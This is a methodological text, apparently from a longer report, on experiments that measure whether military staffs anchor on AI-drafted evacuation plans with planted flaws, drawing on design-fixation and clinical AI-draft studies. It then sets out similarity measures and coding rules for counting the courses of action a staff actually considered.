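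The recording may show why the staff kept the flaw. If someone in staff 2 answered that the AI must have checked the weights, the staff relied on the draft's authority. If someone said that changing the trucks would mean redoing the movement table, the staff kept the flaw to save work. An army could address reliance on the draft through training, and reduce the extra work with software that recalculates the table.

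Researchers also need to check why a flaw disappeared. A staff may switch to the light trucks because there are more of them and never notice the problem with the bridge. Its final plan counts as free of the flaw, but it is not evidence that the staff checks drafts.

The two people who read the orders do not know which version of the draft each staff received. They cannot code the recordings blind, because officers mention the draft as they talk, so they should fix the definitions in advance and work separately. Observers in the room must not react when somebody mentions the bridge. They should not ask the staff to explain its choice of trucks until it has handed in the order, since the question could prompt a check.

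### Other reasons why a flaw survives

A planted flaw might survive because officers lack the knowledge to recognise it, run out of time to look for it, or read carelessly regardless of the text's source. Researchers can test each explanation with an extra group.

The find-the-error group tests whether staffs have the expertise to spot the flaw. If seven of eight similar staffs find the overloaded bridge when they look for errors, ignorance is unlikely to explain why five of eight keep it when they plan. Psychologists use the same reasoning to show that a familiar method can block a better one. *Computer-based ‘mental set’ tasks*, by Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly, describes a classic experiment in which Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with three jars. After five puzzles that needed the same complicated method, many people tried it on a simpler puzzle and, when it failed,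 said the puzzle had no solution. People who received only the simpler puzzle solved it quickly, so it was not too difficult.

Experts are vulnerable too. In studies by Bilalić and colleagues, chess players looked for the quickest checkmate in positions that allowed a familiar one in five moves and a less familiar one in three. Expert players missed the shorter checkmate, but they found it when the researchers changed the position so that the familiar one no longer worked. Experienced engineers on a staff could likewise know how to check a bridge but fail to do so when they already have a set of trucks that looks workable.

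To test whether staffs lacked time to check the draft, eight more staffs receive version A and ten hours instead of eight. If only two of them overload the bridge, time pressure probably explains much of the original result, but if five still do, it probably doesn't. Observers have to record how the staffs spend the extra two hours, because a staff might use them to improve its slides instead of checking the draft.

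Careless reading is harder to separate from anchoring. The experimenter can use the label comparison here too, by giving eight staffs the same flawed text and telling them only about the officer who revised it. If the flaw survives in five of eight plans under each label, the staffs are checking drafts poorly whoever the author is, and a rule aimed only at AI drafts would not fix the problem. If it survives in five plans under the AI label and two under the officer's, trust in the AI may be part of the cause.

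Even if planted flaws survived equally often in AI and officer drafts, this would not rule out anchoring, because staffs can anchor on an officer's proposal too. The staff's planning documents can help distinguish anchoring from oversight. A staff that only copies the name of a truck from one document to another may have overlooked it, but one that calculates loading times for the heavy trucks, assigns drivers to them and wargames the crossing has worked with the choice repeatedly without reconsidering it.

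These three groups require 24 staffs. The find-the-error group comes first, because the experimenter needs it before the main study to choose the flaws.

### Flawed examples in design experiments

Researchers studying design fixation planted flaws in examples long before AI drafts existed. Jansson and Smith (1991) asked designers for a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof disposable coffee cup. Some designers also received a picture of an existing solution with deliberate faults, such as features that contradicted the instructions. Neroni and colleagues recount that designers who saw the pictures tended to repeat their key features, even when the researchers told them to avoid particular ones.

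In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception* (2010), Linsey, Tseng and colleagues gave a group of mostly engineering professors at a workshop in Knoxville, Tennessee, 45 minutes to invent devices for shelling peanuts without electricity in places such as Haiti. Of the 31 people whose work they analysed, nine saw no example. Twelve saw a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells but did not separate the nuts from them, and was too complex and costly for its purpose. Ten saw the same press along with material meant to reduce its influence, including analogies and a list of other energy sources.

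The people who saw only the press reused significantly more of its features than those who saw no example, and a larger share of their designs had petrol engines. The extra material seemed to reduce the copying, but with groups this small the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Those who saw only the press also tended to believe it had helped them, although they produced fewer ideas than the people without it. A military experimenter should therefore not rely on officers to report whether a draft influenced them.

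The result does not transfer directly to plans. Linsey and colleagues asked for as many ideas as possible and offered a prize for the most, so participants lost nothing by including a petrol engine. A staff submits only one plan, and a professor who had to choose one device might have dropped the engine. Several of the press's features were also sound, which makes the petrol engine the closest equivalent to a planted flaw. Even people who had seen no example occasionally proposed a petrol engine.

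Attempts to repeat Jansson and Smith's result have had mixed success. In *Fixation Effects*, Purcell, Williams and Gero found clear fixation when they showed the original picture to designers from the original discipline, but none with designers from other disciplines or with a different picture. *Idea fixation in design* describes later work in which Purcell and Gero found fixation among mechanical engineering students but not industrial design students. One possible explanation is that people fixate on examples that use principles from their own field. If so, logistics officers might be no better than others at resisting a flaw in a logistics plan, and a study that plants only one kind of flaw could easily miss or exaggerate an effect.

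In a larger experiment, people who saw an example had fewer ideas, but they copied more of its features only when the instructions encouraged them to. For *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly asked 303 engineering students for ways to avoid buying a series of bicycles as a child grows. Most saw an example bicycle, with instructions that ranged from forbidding them to use its features to requiring them to. In the first of two rounds, the example's structural features appeared in 12 percent of ideas from students who had not seen it, 11 percent from students who saw it without any instruction, and 57 percent from students required to use them.

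Students without an example often described their ideas only in words, which made such features harder to detect. This should have made students who saw the example seem to copy more, so it cannot explain why those who saw it without instructions did not. The bicycle was not deliberately faulty, so the experiment does not contradict Jansson and Smith on flaws. It does show that the wording used to present an AI draft needs care. "Start from this draft" and "here is a draft" could produce very different rates of flaw survival, and a commander's order to use the draft could have a larger effect than anything in the draft itself.

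Vasconcelos and colleagues also review research on warnings and find inconsistent results. In one experiment, warning people about the flaws in an example was not enough, and the researchers had to tell them not to repeat those flaws. In others, people repeated an example's features even when told not to. There is therefore little reason to rely on a general notice that AI drafts may contain errors until someone has tested it.

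Several experiments have found that people copy flawed examples, but this does not show that they copy them as readily as good ones. To test this, an experimenter has to keep the feature the same and change only whether it is a mistake. The evacuation study could do this by giving eight new staffs the same draft, version A, with engineer data that puts the bridge's limit at 60 tonnes, which makes the heavy trucks a sound choice. If six of these staffs use the heavy trucks, compared with five when the limit is 40 tonnes, the staffs hardly distinguish between good and bad proposals. If all eight use them, checking removes some of the flaws but far from all.

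Most of these experiments tested people working alone. A team has more chances to notice an error, though each member may assume that another has checked. *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013) is a closer model for military research. The researchers gave Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 teams of master's students and tested two remedies, including teaching the teams about fixation beforehand.

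### Doctors and faulty AI drafts

Much like a staff working from an AI-drafted plan, doctors who answer patients' messages with AI help receive a finished text, can change anything in it, and take responsibility for what they send. In 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and planted errors in four of the replies. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Yet 90 percent agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75 percent that they were safe to use.

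These rates of missed errors are alarming, but they don't measure how many errors the drafts caused. No doctors answered the same messages without a draft, and some might have left out the same information or made the same mistake unaided. There was also no separate group that looked only for errors, so lack of knowledge could explain some of the misses. Biro and colleagues could have learned more from the same 20 doctors by giving ten of them drafts with two of the four errors and the other ten drafts with the other two. Each group would have seen correct versions of the drafts that were flawed for the other and so served as its control, as versions A and B do in the evacuation study.

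Human review works much better in some settings. *For the record* cites research in which review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. A misheard word may stand out, and a clinician may remember what the patient said. A flawed plan is more like a wrong but plausible recommendation, which offers neither clue.

AI drafts can also contain dangerous errors that nobody planted. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one, cancer doctors judged that about 7 percent of the drafts for 100 invented messages carried a risk of severe harm or death. Planting one serious flaw in every draft raises the error rate far above this, so the share of staffs that keep the flaw is not an estimate of how many real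 plans would contain one. If 7 percent of AI drafts had a serious flaw and half of those flaws survived, about 3.5 percent of plans would contain a serious flaw from the draft.

Clinicians also leave many drafts unused. In three of the studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, they used between 12 and 20 percent of the drafts in their normal work, though the rate in one later rose to about 36 percent. A flaw in an unused draft does no harm, so an experiment that orders every staff to start from the draft will overstate how often flaws reach real plans in a headquarters where officers can ignore it. The experimenter should let staffs discard the draft, record which ones do, and still count them in the group that received it.

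## Measuring how closely the final plan follows the draft

An AI draft for the evacuation contains many choices besides the few that the experimenter set at random or turned into flaws. A similarity score covers the whole draft by measuring how much of it appears in the final plan. The score is hard to interpret on its own, because two staffs planning the same mission will write similar plans even if neither has seen a draft. The experimenter has to choose what to compare and then find out how similar the plans would be without the draft.

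### Wording, structure and content

Two orders can be alike in their wording, their structure or their content (the tasks assigned to each unit). Comparing structure reveals little about how closely a plan follows the draft, because every US Army operation order has the same five paragraphs. Wording also overlaps, because every order for the evacuation names the same town, port, bridge and battalions and describes tasks in the same doctrinal terms. Even when two staffs disagree about nearly everything, their orders still share hundreds of words.

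Paraphrase causes the opposite error. Suppose the draft reads, "The reserve waits at the sawmill." One staff writes, "The reserve waits at the quarry," which changes only one word but rejects the draft's location. Another writes, "Keep one company near the sawmill, ready to respond," which keeps the location even though the whole sentence is reworded.

To compare content, two readers break each order into tuples. A tuple is a short record of one assignment, listing the unit, task, place, time and purpose. Four of the ten tuples in version A might be:

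| Unit | Task | Place | Time | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st Battalion | Secure the road | Town to port | Two hours before the move | Protect the convoy |
| Military police | Lead the convoy out | Town | 0300 | Begin the move |
| Port company | Load civilians | East pier | On arrival | Fill the ships by evening |
| Reserve company | Wait | Sawmill | From the start of the move | Answer an attack on the road |

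The readers record only the tasks that the brigade gives to units directly under it. Otherwise, a staff that wrote instructions for every platoon would have a far longer list than one that left those instructions to the battalions. The readers choose tasks from a standard list, so nobody has to guess whether two verbs mean the same thing. They record the start of the move as a clock time and all other times relative to it. If they used clock times throughout, a plan that set the start two hours later than the draft but changed nothing else would match almost none of the draft's times.

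Two tuples match if their times are within half an hour of each other and the other four elements agree. The readers should code the final orders before they see either version of the draft, because someone who already knows the draft's tuples may read them into an ambiguous order.

### Measures of wording

The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either:

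J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. When the items are words, it wrongly ranks the quarry sentence above the paraphrase of the draft's sentence about the reserve. The quarry sentence and the draft's sentence have six different words between them and share four, which gives a score of 0.67. The paraphrase and the draft's sentence have twelve and share only "the" and "sawmill", which gives 0.17.

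Edit distance, which Hazra and colleagues used for scientific abstracts, counts single-character changes. It tends to grow with the length of the text, so the experimenter has to divide it by length to compare orders. It is also a poor measure of how much a change matters. Turning "east pier" into "west pier" takes only two changes but sends 3,000 civilians to a different pier. Moving a 300-character paragraph to another page can take 600 changes without altering the plan.

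Edit distance and message length are common measures of how much clinicians change AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Length is the weaker measure because it can miss changes in wording. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) used the difference in word count between the draft and the reply to calculate the percentage of words that clinicians adjusted. By this calculation, a clinician who replaced every word but kept the same word count would have adjusted 0 percent.

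Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also used two standard word-overlap scores. ROUGE-1 is the share of the draft's words that appear in the reply, and BLEU-1 is roughly the share of the reply's words that come from the draft. In 302 replies, clinicians started from a draft but rewrote almost all of it, by the researchers' threshold. The median ROUGE-1 for these replies was 0.58 and the median BLEU-1 was 0.01, so more than half of the draft survived by the first measure but almost none by the second.

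Embeddings are an attempt to compare meaning instead of words. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists, and ‖u‖ is the length of u as an arrow. A cosine of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. Comparing embeddings can detect some paraphrases, but the cosine does not show which choices two plans share, and it depends on the embedding model. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, note that there are millions of embedding models, and they named seven in advance instead of relying on one.

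Before using an embedding model, the experimenter should use it to compute the cosine similarity between versions A and B of the draft. The versions differ in every feature under study, but most of their sentences are the same. If their similarity is 0.98, keeping or rejecting all those features changes the score by only about 0.02, which ordinary differences in style could easily hide.

### Distances from automated planning

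Researchers who build planning programs can compare content directly, because a program's plan is already a list of actions. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that when a program's plan no longer fits the situation, the new plan should stay close to the old one, a property they called stability. They found that repairing the old plan produced more stable plans than planning again from scratch. Their measure counts the actions removed from the old plan and the actions added to make the new one, as Patrón and Birch (2009) explain in *Plan proximity*.

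Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007), in *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, had the opposite aim. They wanted sets of plans that differ, so that one may still work when another fails. Their action distance divides the missing and extra actions by the combined length of the two plans:

distance(A, B) = (|A − B| + |B − A|) / (|A| + |B|)

A − B means the actions in A that are not in B. Suppose a draft has 10 tuples, the final plan has 12, and they share 8. The final plan lacks two of the draft's tuples and has four new ones, so the distance is 6/(10 + 12), or 0.27, and the similarity is 0.73. Their Jaccard similarity is 8/14, or 0.57. *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning* (2023) describes Srivastava and colleagues' measures as Jaccard similarity, but their published formula counts each shared action twice in the denominator.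 Anyone who publishes a similarity score therefore needs to publish the formula too.

Srivastava and colleagues also noticed that when one plan is much longer than the other, almost all of the distance can come from one side of the comparison. A staff that keeps all 10 of the draft's tuples and adds 15 of its own has a Jaccard similarity of 10/25, or 0.40, although it rejected nothing. The experimenter should also report the share of the draft that the staff kept (10 of 10) and the share of the final plan that matches the draft (10 of 25).

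Sets ignore the order of actions, which can matter in a plan. Patrón and Birch compare a plan with A before B to one with B before A, which are identical as sets. They instead find the longest sequence of actions that both plans contain in the same order, and count everything else as missing or extra. Here one action is missing and one is extra, out of four across the two plans, so the distance is 0.5. In a brigade, many units act at once, and a single sequence would impose an order that the plan doesn't have, so it is simpler to record a time in each tuple.

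Patrón and Birch also compare two plans by the situation each is expected to produce. This would not help with the evacuation, because every acceptable plan ends with 3,000 civilians on ships.

Plans can also differ in how their actions depend on one another. There is a causal link between two actions when one makes the other possible, as securing the road lets the convoy move. In an example from *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011), two three-action plans share two actions. Their distance is 0.5 by actions and 4/7, or 0.57, by causal links. The gap can be much wider. When Srivastava and colleagues had a program find plans with different causal links for a set of logistics problems, the plans differed on average less than half as much in their actions as in their causal links. A staff could likewise keep most of a draft's actions and change how they fit together. A program needs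 a model of the whole problem to work out causal links, but staffs usually write them down as the purpose of each task, so the tuples include purpose.

### Scoring plans against a draft the staff never saw

The staff's 12-tuple plan shares 8 tuples with version A, which has 10. Together the two plans contain 10 + 12 − 8 = 14 distinct tuples, so their Jaccard similarity is 8/14, or 0.57. To tell whether that is high, the experimenter needs to know how similar to version A a plan written without the draft would be.

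Suppose an unaided staff writes a plan of 11 tuples, 5 of which match version A. The similarity is 5/16, or 0.31. The unaided staff never saw version A, so this overlap comes from the shared mission, map and training, or from chance. For this staff, version A is a held-out draft, one that the staff never saw and the experimenter uses only for scoring.

Excess similarity is the similarity of final plans to the draft that was shown, minus the similarity to a held-out draft:

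excess similarity = 0.57 − 0.31 = 0.26

One plan from each group is enough to show the arithmetic, but for a real estimate, researchers would average the scores of all eight staffs in each group and repeat the calculation for version B.

Version B can also serve as the held-out draft for a staff that received version A. Suppose the coding puts each of the four arbitrary features and the two flawed parts in its own tuple. The two versions then share their other four tuples. The staff's plan contains the four shared tuples, four of those found only in version A, and one found only in version B. It matches 5 of version B's 10 tuples, which gives a similarity of 5/17, or 0.29. The excess is 0.28.

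The results are close, but the two baselines measure different things. Excess over unaided plans includes everything the draft contributed, such as the single convoy that both versions propose. The excess also depends on how much detail the unaided staffs include. If the unaided plan had only 7 tuples and still matched 5, its similarity would be 5/12, or 0.42, and the excess would fall to 0.15.

Scoring the same plan against both versions removes the problem of detail, but it cannot measure the influence of anything the versions share. It also counts some changes twice, because a staff that switches from the west pier to the east gains a match with version A and loses one with version B. The experimenter should therefore choose a baseline before the study and never compare an excess from one baseline with an excess from the other.

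### Baselines in studies of writing

In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Welzel and Vincent (2026) used a held-out text in this way and called it a counterfactual baseline. Their 47 participants, recruited online, read a short story by O. Henry and completed two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. In one task they judged a character's decision, and the suggestion was a complete answer. In the other they rewrote the final scene, and the suggestion was an outline. Welzel and Vincent compared every text with the suggestion for its task, whether or not the writer had seen it.

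| Similarity to the suggestion | Writer had not seen it | Writer had seen it | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words (Jaccard) | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structure (cosine of words tagged by part of speech) | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning (cosine of embeddings) | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

People who saw the AI's suggestion scored 0.676 on embedding similarity to it, compared with 0.642 for people who had never seen it. Without this baseline, the 0.676 could be mistaken for evidence that people adopted most of the AI's ideas. The difference of 0.034 is not statistically significant, but with only 47 participants, the study can't rule out an effect on meaning. The other increases are small too, and Welzel and Vincent treat them as exploratory because they tested several related measures.

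Most of the effect appeared in the task with the complete answer, where word similarity rose from 0.104 to 0.128. In the task with the outline, only sentiment changed significantly. Complete drafts may influence people more than outlines do, but differences between the tasks could also explain the result. A military experiment could test this by giving some staffs a full draft and others an outline of that draft for the same mission.

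Of the 37 participants who said they had used the suggestion, 22 said it gave them direction and only 10 mentioned its wording. If they described their work accurately, much of the influence was on ideas, which word counts measure poorly. Coding a plan's content is slower than running a program over its text, but it measures much better what these participants said they had taken from the suggestion.

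People who decline a draft cannot replace a control group that never saw it. In Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues' hospital study, clinicians read the AI's draft and then chose whether to start from it or from a blank page. The median ROUGE-1 was 0.86 for replies that kept a substantial part of the draft and 0.16 for replies started from a blank page. That gap exaggerates the draft's effect, because clinicians probably kept the drafts that already matched what they wanted to write. The researchers also chose the replies in the higher group for their overlap with the draft, which almost guaranteed a high score.

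### When the staff already has a plan

If a staff sketches its own plan before receiving the draft, the experimenter can measure how far it moves. Suppose the 11-tuple plan and the 12-tuple plan came from the same staff, one before it saw version A and the other after. Its distance from the draft, which is 1 minus the similarity, fell from 0.69 to 0.43:

share of the distance moved = (0.69 − 0.43) / 0.69 = 0.38

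The staff moved 38 percent of the way to the draft, so their weight of advice was 0.38. This measure was adapted from numerical estimates to plans. For example, someone who first guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 138 also has a weight of advice of 0.38.

The comparison is imperfect because a number can only move up or down, while a plan can change in many ways. A staff could replace half of its tuples with new ideas of its own and still score 0, because the plan ended up exactly as far from the draft as before. The score is also unstable when the first plan already resembles the draft, and it is undefined when the two are identical.

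First plans are also usually rough. As a staff fills in a sketch, it adds obvious assignments that the draft probably contains too, so its plan moves towards the draft even if the staff hasn't read it. To measure this drift, the experimenter can have unaided staffs hand in a sketch at the same hour, then score their sketches and final plans against version A. If their plans move 10 percent of the way towards version A, the remaining 28 of the 38 percentage points can be attributed to the draft, though they still include justified reliance on it.

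### Similarity between staffs

A draft may also make different staffs' plans more alike, which would help an enemy predict them. Similarity to the draft does not measure this, because two staffs that each keep five of the draft's ten tuples are equally close to the draft whether they kept the same five or have no tuples in common.

Jo and Raghavan measured similarity between participants by comparing each text with all the others in its group. For staffs, with S as any of the similarity measures and n as the number of staffs in the group, the score of staff i is:

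average similarity of staff i = (sum of S(i, j) over every other staff j) / (n − 1)

The plans from eight staffs form 28 pairs, but the pairs are not independent observations because each plan appears in seven of them. Jo and Raghavan allowed for this by recalculating the result with one participant left out at a time.

They ran two randomised trials. In one, 200 people wrote short stories of 250 to 350 words, and in the other, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of the participants in each trial could use an AI assistant as they liked, and most of these asked it for at least one complete draft. The first AI drafts were on average 43 percent more alike than the texts participants eventually submitted on embedding measures, and 36 percent more alike on measures of wording. Editing and further requests to the AI removed much of this similarity, but in 19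 of 28 embedding comparisons, the final texts of people with AI were still significantly more alike than those of people without it.

In the story trial, the difference in wording almost disappeared while the difference in embeddings remained. Participants seem to have changed the AI's phrases more thoroughly than its narrative and style. Welzel and Vincent found a significant increase in shared words but not in embedding similarity. The two results do not contradict each other, because Welzel and Vincent measured similarity to a suggestion and the story trial measured similarity between writers. But a military study that used only one kind of score could miss an effect that the other would detect.

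Jo and Raghavan also tested the effect of rewards, promising half of the participants bonuses for originality and the rest bonuses for quality. In the pitch trial, AI users rewarded for originality wrote less similar texts on six of the seven embedding measures. The smaller story trial showed no significant difference. A commander who asks for a plan the enemy won't expect might therefore lead staffs to follow a draft less closely, though a trial of people writing camera pitches is weak evidence about officers. All staffs in an experiment should at least receive the same instructions about what the commander values.

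In the evacuation study, the best comparison is between pairs of staffs given the same version of the draft and pairs given different versions. Suppose same-version pairs average 0.50 and different-version pairs average 0.38. All the staffs planned the same mission from equally detailed drafts, so apart from chance, the gap of 0.12 comes from the features that differ between versions. Comparing same-version pairs with pairs of unaided staffs would also include the effect of everything the versions share.

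### What edit histories add

Saved versions of the order show how a staff arrived at its final plan. Jo and Raghavan recorded each text every five seconds and found that the texts of people with AI became steadily less alike as the session went on. An experimenter could score the similarity of a staff's plan to the draft every half hour and see whether it falls during the wargame, just before the deadline or not at all.

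Histories can also show where a phrase came from. Jo and Raghavan calculated the share of word sequences in each final text that had first appeared in the AI's output, using sequences of ten words for stories and three for pitches. They excluded sequences that the participant had already typed in the request. A military experimenter can use the same rule to exclude phrases that both the draft and the staff took from the division's order. The method can't detect paraphrase, although its results correlated closely with those of a version based on embeddings. Most participants kept either a great deal of the AI's text or very little, so an average would describe few of them. The experimenter should publish each staff's score as well as the mean.

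The number of edits is a poor guide to how independent a final plan is of the draft. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) analysed keystrokes from 869 of the sessions in which participants in Hazra and colleagues' study edited abstracts. Participants made an average of about 270 edits per session. Yet the edited AI abstracts still had stronger sentences and weaker links between them than the edited human abstracts, much as they had before editing.

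The type of edit is more informative. Da Silva and colleagues grouped the keystrokes into bursts and sorted these into four families:

| Type of edit | Share of bursts | Equivalent in an evacuation plan |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 30% | Move the reserve from the sawmill to the quarry |
| Expansion | 28% | Add a second aid station |
| Pruning | 23% | Delete a guard post |
| Restructuring | 19% | Replace the single convoy with waves |

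A staff that only expands a draft leaves all of its choices in place. Restructuring is the strongest sign that a staff has reworked the plan. When editors with a master's degree or higher knew that an AI had written the abstract, the share of restructuring fell by 16 percentage points and the share of substitution rose by 19. If officers respond in the same way, telling them that an AI wrote the draft could lead them to replace details but keep the main idea.

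Edit histories don't record what happens away from the keyboard. A staff may debate the pier for an hour at a map and leave the text unchanged, so the experimenter also needs the recordings. The staffs should not see their similarity scores while they work, because a staff that knew about the score could lower it by paraphrasing. In a small follow-up, Welzel and Vincent gave four students a live display of how closely their writing matched the AI's. One student tried to lower the match, and another concluded that there was room to use more of the AI's text.

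### Scoring only the random features

Even if aided plans resemble the draft much more than unaided plans do, this does not show anchoring, because the excess similarity includes justified reliance. Welzel and Vincent similarly call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for adoption shown to do harm. Low similarity doesn't prove independence either. Every tuple counts equally, so a staff could lower the score by changing eight minor assignments while keeping the draft's main idea.

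The score is easier to interpret if it counts only the four features that were set at random. For each plan, the experimenter takes the share of these features that match the draft version the staff received and subtracts the share that match the other version. The staff with the 12-tuple plan kept version A's pier, start time and reserve site but used the 2nd Battalion on the road, as in version B, so its score is 3/4 − 1/4, or 0.50. A plain share works better than Jaccard similarity because nearly every plan has to take one of two options for each feature.

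If the groups are the same size, the average of these scores equals the average steering effect of the four features. For the pier alone, the average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, as before.

The full score and the restricted score can differ. Suppose the staffs have an average excess similarity of 0.26 over unaided plans, but only 0.05 on the random features. Most of the similarity would then come from choices for which the draft may have given good reasons, and a commander would have little reason to worry. If the average on the random features were 0.50, the staffs would also be following the draft where it contained no useful information. The restricted score is too coarse to judge a single staff, because with four features, a plan that takes one of the two options each time can score only −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1.

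## Counting the alternatives a staff really considered

To find out whether an AI draft narrows a staff's search, an experimenter has to count the alternative courses of action (COAs) the staff considered, because the final order does not show them. The number of COAs the staff briefed to the commander is the easiest to collect, but it is a poor guide to how many the staff took seriously.

### Throwaway courses of action

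Staffs expect to show a commander several COAs. *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025) says that Army doctrine produces three so that the commander has options. In *Field Grade Tales From a Former OC/T* (From the Green Notebook, 2018), a former trainer of Army units writes that there is no set number, and that a staff needs only enough to give the commander a choice. A staff that has already settled on one COA therefore still has a reason to present others.

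Officers call the extra courses of action (COAs) throwaways. Chersicla (2023), in *A Lesson from History*, defines a throwaway as a COA that a planner presents presuming the commander will not choose it. A planner may do this to steer the commander towards a favourite, because the commander's preference seems to make other plans pointless, or because time has run out. Brender, a retired major who has taught the planning process, describes staffs "habituated to producing a directed COA (with two throwaways)".

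In *RPD*, a memoir of his time in the US Marine Corps, Schmitt recalls a major explaining during a field exercise how three courses of action (COAs) were usually written. The first was the one the commander was expected to choose, the second was roughly its opposite, to highlight the favourite's advantages, and the third was absurd. By custom, the favourite was presented in the middle. On that occasion the battalion commander picked the absurd COA because he thought it would surprise the enemy, and the battalion did poorly. The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* describes the same trick in foreign and defence policy, where officials place their own recommendation between two extremes.

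These anecdotes don't show how common throwaways are, but they are reason enough not to rely on the number of briefed COAs as a measure. If every staff in the evacuation study briefs three COAs out of habit, the count will be the same in every group, even if the staffs with a draft spend nearly all their time on the draft's COA. AI also makes throwaways easier to produce, since a language model can write two weak COAs in seconds.

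### When two options are different

The doctrinal test that COAs be distinguishable does not settle how different they have to be. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, for example, lists the criterion as "COAs differ from each other". An experimenter needs a stricter rule, which can use five dimensions:

| Dimension | Example of a difference in the evacuation |
|---|---|
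| Main effort | Securing the road or speeding up the port |
| Scheme of manoeuvre | Trucks all the way, or on foot as far as the bridge |
| Phasing | One convoy or three waves |
| Use of the reserve | Waiting at a fixed site or escorting civilians |
| Task organisation | Military police under the brigade or under a battalion |

Under this rule, two options are different if they differ on at least two dimensions. A single difference isn't enough because staffs often change one element while refining a COA, but requiring four would group some rival plans together as one.

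*21st Century Operations and the Art of War Gaming* (Benson, 2012) describes a borderline case from Baghdad in 2010. US Forces-Iraq had two COAs for the last year of the campaign. In one, the three American divisions would train the Iraqi divisions throughout their areas. In the other, they would concentrate on selected Iraqi divisions and move some brigades to support a main effort. Benson's team, which had come from Fort Leavenworth to help, saw little difference between the two, but the headquarters' planners thought it was too late to develop others. The two-dimension rule would count both because they differ in main effort and task organisation, so it treats COAs as distinct more readily than the experienced planners there did.

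The experimenter should choose the threshold before the study. Planners who will not take part can sort pairs of evacuation COAs by whether the two share an idea, and the experimenter can adopt the threshold that best reproduces their sorting. An experimenter who chose it after seeing the results could pick whichever threshold gave the largest effect.

Design researchers have to make a similar decision when they count ideas. Vasconcelos and colleagues reanalysed another experiment that used the problem of outgrown bicycles. In that experiment, the evaluators counted several solutions as one idea if the solutions shared a mechanism and could fit into a single bicycle without interfering with one another. If a student drew two solutions for the same part, such as the wheel, the evaluators counted two ideas.

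The first half of that rule works for military plans. A second aid station can be added to almost any COA, so it is not an alternative COA. The second half would count too many alternatives, since two plans that differ only in whether they use the east or west pier would count separately.

### When a staff has considered an option

An option should count only if the staff also worked on it. The coding rule has four steps:

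1. The coders list every option that anyone on the staff mentions, draws or types, with the time it first appeared.
2. They describe each option on the five dimensions.
3. In order of appearance, they keep each option that differs on at least two dimensions from every option they have already kept.
4. They count the options on which the staff did some work before choosing its COA. The work can be a sketch, a calculation, a wargame turn or an argued rejection, in which someone gives a reason against that particular option.

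The order in the third step affects the count. If the second option differs from the first on one dimension, and the third differs from the second on another, the first and third differ on two. Starting from the first option gives two alternatives, but starting from the second gives only one, so all coders have to use the same order.

Here is how the rule applies to one invented staff that received version A of the evacuation draft:

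| Option | Differs from those already kept | Work before the choice | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single convoy, from the draft | First option | Timings and a wargame | Yes |
| Same convoy, west pier | No dimension | Loading times | No |
| Three waves, with the reserve as escort | Phasing, reserve | Sketch and argued rejection | Yes |
| Walk to the bridge, then trucks | Scheme, task organisation | One remark | No |
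| Walk all the way at night | Scheme, main effort | None (sketched later for the briefing) | No |

This staff briefed the convoy, the waves and the night walk, but it considered only the first two. The night walk doesn't count because the staff drew it up after making its choice. The test of difference alone would not have excluded it, since an absurd COA, like the one in the major's recipe, differs from the favourite on almost every dimension. A staff can still inflate the count by sketching throwaway COAs early, which is one reason to measure effort as well.

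The draft's COA counts as an alternative if it meets the same criteria as any other. Excluding it would make staffs with a draft appear to consider fewer alternatives even if the draft had no effect on their search, because many of them would have thought of that COA anyway. The experimenter can separately report how many alternatives the staff came up with itself.

Two coders should apply the rule separately, without seeing the draft or knowing which group a staff was in. Any mention of the draft in a transcript would reveal the group, so an assistant should first remove those remarks and redraw all the sketches in one style.

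Suppose they judge 90 options from the 24 staffs. Both count 46 and both reject 30, so they agree on 76, or 84.4 percent. The first coder counts 54 in all and the second 52, and coders with those rates would agree on 51.6 percent of the options by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance for two coders, is then:

kappa = (0.844 − 0.516) / (1 − 0.516) = 0.68

This is fairly good agreement, but the coders disagree on 14 options, which a third person has to settle. The experimenter should also report how many options only one coder noticed, since kappa covers only the options on the common list.

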